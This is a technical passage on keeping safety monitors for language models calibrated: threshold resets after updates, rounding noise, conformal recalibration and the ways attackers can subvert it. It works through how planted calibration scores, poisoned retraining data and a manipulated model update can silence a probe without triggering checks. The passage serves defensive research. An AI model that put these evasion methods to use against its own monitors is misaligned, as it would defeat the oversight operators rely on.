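Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored prompts was the simplest repair and worked best. It brought the average false-alarm rate to within 2% of its target in each of the first nine cases, but it doesn't restore the old detection rate. For the Mistral chat model, detection rose from 40% to 79% after the update, then fell to 35% when the threshold was reset. The apparent improvement had come entirely from the higher false-alarm rate.

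Repairs that relied on live traffic were less dependable. One kept the threshold at the same rank among recent, unlabelled prompts, which worked while the share of harmful prompts stayed at 1%. When that share rose to 5%, harmful prompts filled the highest ranks and pushed the threshold up, and detection fell to 21–32%. Another re-estimated the average and spread of each activation from live traffic, but left the false-alarm rate at 5 to 24 times its target.

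### Numerical differences between runs

Even without an update, a probe can give the same input slightly different scores. Computers round intermediate results, so a sum can vary with the order in which the numbers are added, and on a graphics processor that order can depend on how many inputs it handles at once. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the effect with 768 probes on three language models, using film reviews and text-message spam.

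When the probes read only the prompt, changing the batch size or numerical precision between runs changed 0.076% of verdicts. None of 201,960 verdicts changed when the model used 32-bit numbers and only the batch size varied. When the probes read text as the model generated it, 2.8% of verdicts changed, mainly because rounding had changed the text. In a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size altered the generated text within the first 20 tokens in 25% of cases. Verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the text differed, but in at most 0.15% where it was the same.

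Khatri's figure of 0.076% comes from probes used for ordinary two-class classification. It is a poor guide for a false-alarm limit of 0.1%, because far fewer harmless inputs lie close to such a strict threshold. In the running example, if two runs differed by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.01, they would disagree on about 0.003% of harmless exchanges. Changes in the two directions would nearly cancel, so the false-alarm rate would stay at 0.1%. At a 1% threshold, Shire and Kim found that moving a model to another type of graphics processor changed the false-alarm rate by at most 0.3% of its value.

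Rounding is therefore a minor problem for a monitor that classifies requests. A monitor that classifies answers may give different results for the same request because the answer can change, so evaluators should test it with the settings used in deployment and repeat each request.

### What conformal recalibration assumes

Resetting a threshold on fresh scores can guarantee that the average false-alarm rate stays at or below $\alpha$. This conformal guarantee requires the $n$ calibration scores and the new harmless score to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the $n+1$ scores is equally likely.

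An update to the model breaks exchangeability if the operator compares old calibration scores with new ones. Scoring the stored prompts again restores it, provided that users still send the same kinds of prompts. If users have changed, the operator needs new prompts or has to reweight the old ones. The weight of an input is how much more common it has become:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

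For a new input $x$, the threshold is the lowest $t$ that satisfies

$$\frac{w(x) + \sum_{i:\, s_i > t} w(x_i)}{w(x) + \sum_i w(x_i)} \le \alpha$$

where $s_i$ is the score of calibration input $x_i$. With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal rule.

Weighting has a serious weakness at strict limits. With 10,000 calibration inputs whose weights average 1, and a limit of 0.1%, no threshold satisfies the condition once $w(x)$ exceeds about 10. The system therefore cannot flag an input of a kind that has become more than about ten times as common, as happens with a new attack. At a 5% limit, this happens only when $w(x)$ exceeds about 526.

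The weights are also hard to estimate. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tried the method on four safety classifiers. For each, another model was trained to tell old inputs from new ones by their internal representations. For three classifiers, that model separated the two groups perfectly, which pushed every weight to the lowest value the software allowed. Equal weights have no effect, so the adaptation stopped working without any warning.

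When the inputs had changed over time, compressing the representations to 32 numbers raised coverage by 33 percentage points for one classifier and 20.5 for another. Coverage is the share of inputs whose set of possible labels includes the right one. Leong did not measure this effect for other kinds of change, and points out that estimated weights carry no guarantee.

### Planted calibration scores

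Recalibration also gives attackers something to aim at. Suppose an attacker can add $m$ inputs to a calibration set of $n$ harmless ones, and that the planted inputs score higher than all the others. The operator chooses a threshold that a share $\alpha$ of all the scores exceeds. The planted scores use up part of that allowance, so the share of harmless inputs above the threshold is only

$$\frac{\alpha(n+m) - m}{n} = \alpha - (1-\alpha)\frac{m}{n}$$

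Each planted input lowers the true false-alarm rate by about $1/n$, whatever the limit $\alpha$. With 10,000 inputs, that reduction is 1/500 of a 5% limit but 1/10 of a 0.1% limit. Once the share of planted inputs exceeds $\alpha$, the threshold lies above every harmless score and the attacker controls where it is set.

The next table applies this to the running example with 10,000 calibration inputs in total, ignoring chance variation and assuming the planted inputs outscore nearly all attacks.

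| False-alarm limit | Scores allowed above the threshold | Attacks detected, none planted | 5 planted | 11 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| 1% | 100 | 75% | 74% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 46% | 39% | almost none |

Choosing the threshold more cautiously makes it easier for an attacker to control. The order-statistic rule with 95% confidence allows only four of the 10,000 scores above a 0.1% threshold, so an attacker can control the threshold with five planted inputs. With 2,995 inputs, the minimum for the rule, the threshold is the highest score, and an attacker can set it with one planted input.

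Shire and Kim's experiments match this arithmetic. Planting five prompts among 1,000 lowered detection at the reset threshold by at least ten percentage points in four of nine cases. With ten planted prompts, equal to the 1% limit, the probe caught between 0.6% and 1.7% of harmful prompts in all nine. The repair based on ranks in live traffic was somewhat harder to disrupt. It still caught 15% to 49% of harmful prompts when the attacker controlled 1% of the traffic sample, but less than 2% when the attacker controlled 2%.

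In a voice verifier, the same attack locks out genuine speakers but doesn't help impostors get in. To lower the threshold, an attacker would have to plant low scores, which is much less effective. Adding 1,000 low-scoring recordings to 10,000 honest ones increases the number allowed above a 0.1% threshold only from 10 to 11. To double the true false-accept rate, the attacker would have to plant as many recordings as there are honest ones.

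Attackers can also target the training data. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that poisoning about 1% of the data used to retrain a safety classifier on new attacks could cause both widespread false alarms on chosen subjects and missed attacks.

### Attacks on false-discovery control

Some systems judge inputs in batches and limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged inputs that are harmless. This deals directly with the base-rate problem, in which most refusals are wrong even at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. The system first converts each score into a conformal p-value, based on how many of the $n$ calibration scores exceed it:

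$$p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i > s_j\}}{n+1}$$

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of the $m$ inputs in the batch and finds the largest $r$ for which the $r$-th lowest p-value is at most $\alpha r/m$. It flags the inputs with the $r$ lowest p-values. When the harmless inputs are exchangeable, the false discovery rate stays at or below $\alpha$.

Zhang, Pournaderi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Conformal Novelty Detection*, studied an attacker who alters harmless inputs in the batch so that the system flags them. The attacker leaves the calibration data alone. If the batch contains $m_0$ harmless inputs, the attacker alters $m_a$ of them, and the system then flags $R$ inputs, the false discovery rate is at most

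$$\frac{m_0 - m_a}{m}\,\alpha + m_a\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\max(R, 1)}\right]$$

The first term covers the unaltered harmless inputs, for which the original guarantee still holds. The second allows for the system flagging every altered harmless input. Suppose a batch of 1,000 inputs contains 900 harmless ones and the limit is 10%. If an attacker alters 200 of the harmless inputs and the system flags 300 inputs in total, the bound is 7% + 67%, or 74%.

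The experiments used batches of this size. In the results below, the attacker saw only which inputs the system had flagged, trained a substitute model on those labels and attacked the substitute.

| Data | False discovery rate without attack | 10 inputs altered | 200 inputs altered | Estimated bound for 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | 8% | 10% | 64% | 85% |
| Space shuttle sensors | 1% | 9% | 70% | 73% |
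| Network intrusions | 4% | 9% | 67% | 69% |
| Mammograms | 4% | 7% | 57% | 88% |

Altering 1% of the batch had little effect, but altering 20% made most flags wrong. The proof assumes an attacker who knows which inputs are harmless, so it doesn't directly cover the attacker in the table, although the measured rates stayed below the bound. The attacks looked for small changes but had no fixed perturbation budget, so these rates may overstate what an attacker could achieve with only slight changes to an input.

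The attack raised the share of real card fraud that the system caught from 78% to 95%, so an operator who watched only the detection rate would have missed the attack. The rate rose because the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure becomes more lenient as it flags more inputs, and because some of the inputs the attacker altered were fraudulent.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked a second detection method, with and without an adjustment that makes the guarantee hold with high probability for the particular calibration set in use. The adjustment does not protect against altered inputs. Under attack, the false discovery rate was between 41% and 69% with the adjustment and between 45% and 65% without it.

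They leave attacks on the calibration data for future work, but the p-value formula suggests that these would be severe. Suppose the scoring function is fixed, and ten of the 1,000 calibration inputs are planted and outscore everything in the batch. Then no p-value can be below 11/1,001, or 1.1%. At a 10% limit, the procedure would need at least 110 p-values close to that minimum to flag anything. A batch with 100 real outliers would rarely have that many, so the system would usually flag nothing.

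### What each remedy detects and misses

| Remedy | Detects or repairs | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrating on recent traffic | Changes in what users send | Planted inputs and changes in the share of attacks, both of which move the threshold |
| Scoring a trusted set of harmless prompts | Changes in the false-alarm rate after an update | Changes in users' habits, and attacks that leave harmless scores alone |
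| Scoring a secret set of harmful prompts | Lost detection of the kinds of harm it covers | New kinds of attack |
| Monitoring the share of traffic flagged | Large, sudden changes | Their cause, and most evasion |

The flag rate is easy to monitor but hard to interpret because, as Shire and Kim point out, it depends on both the false-alarm rate and the share of harmful inputs. In the earlier example of a million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, the classifier flags about 1,046. That count would roughly double if the false-alarm rate doubled, or if the share of harmful exchanges rose from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 440. If every attacker learned to evade the classifier, the count would fall only to 1,000, and chance alone varies it by about 32 a day.

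Monitoring the whole distribution of scores uses more information. Leong compared the latest 100 scores with a reference sample and detected 87% of changes, after 40 inputs on average. But this test was easy, because the changed inputs were mostly harmful and the reference inputs were harmless. On mixed production traffic, the monitor's false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent until Leong recalibrated it. A window of 100 inputs is also far too small to show changes in the top 0.1% of scores.

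A trusted set of harmless prompts can't reveal an attack that affects only harmful ones. Shire and Kim tested an attacker who controls the model update and wants the probe to miss one category of harm. For one of three categories, the attack succeeded in three of five attempts, cutting detection by at least ten percentage points without triggering the checks on AUC or estimated false-alarm rate. Testing the probe on 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category revealed all three successful attacks. But they designed this check after seeing the attack, and nobody tried to evade it.

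A trusted set also goes out of date, and keeping it current means taking new inputs from users, some of whom may be attackers. Strict limits make those inputs easier to screen, because only the highest scores affect the threshold. With 10,000 inputs and a 0.1% limit, people could read the top 50 and remove any harmful prompts an attacker had planted. But they would have no reason to remove a harmless prompt, even if an attacker had chosen it for its high score. In Shire and Kim's tests, attackers who planted harmless prompts needed at least as many as those who planted harmful ones.
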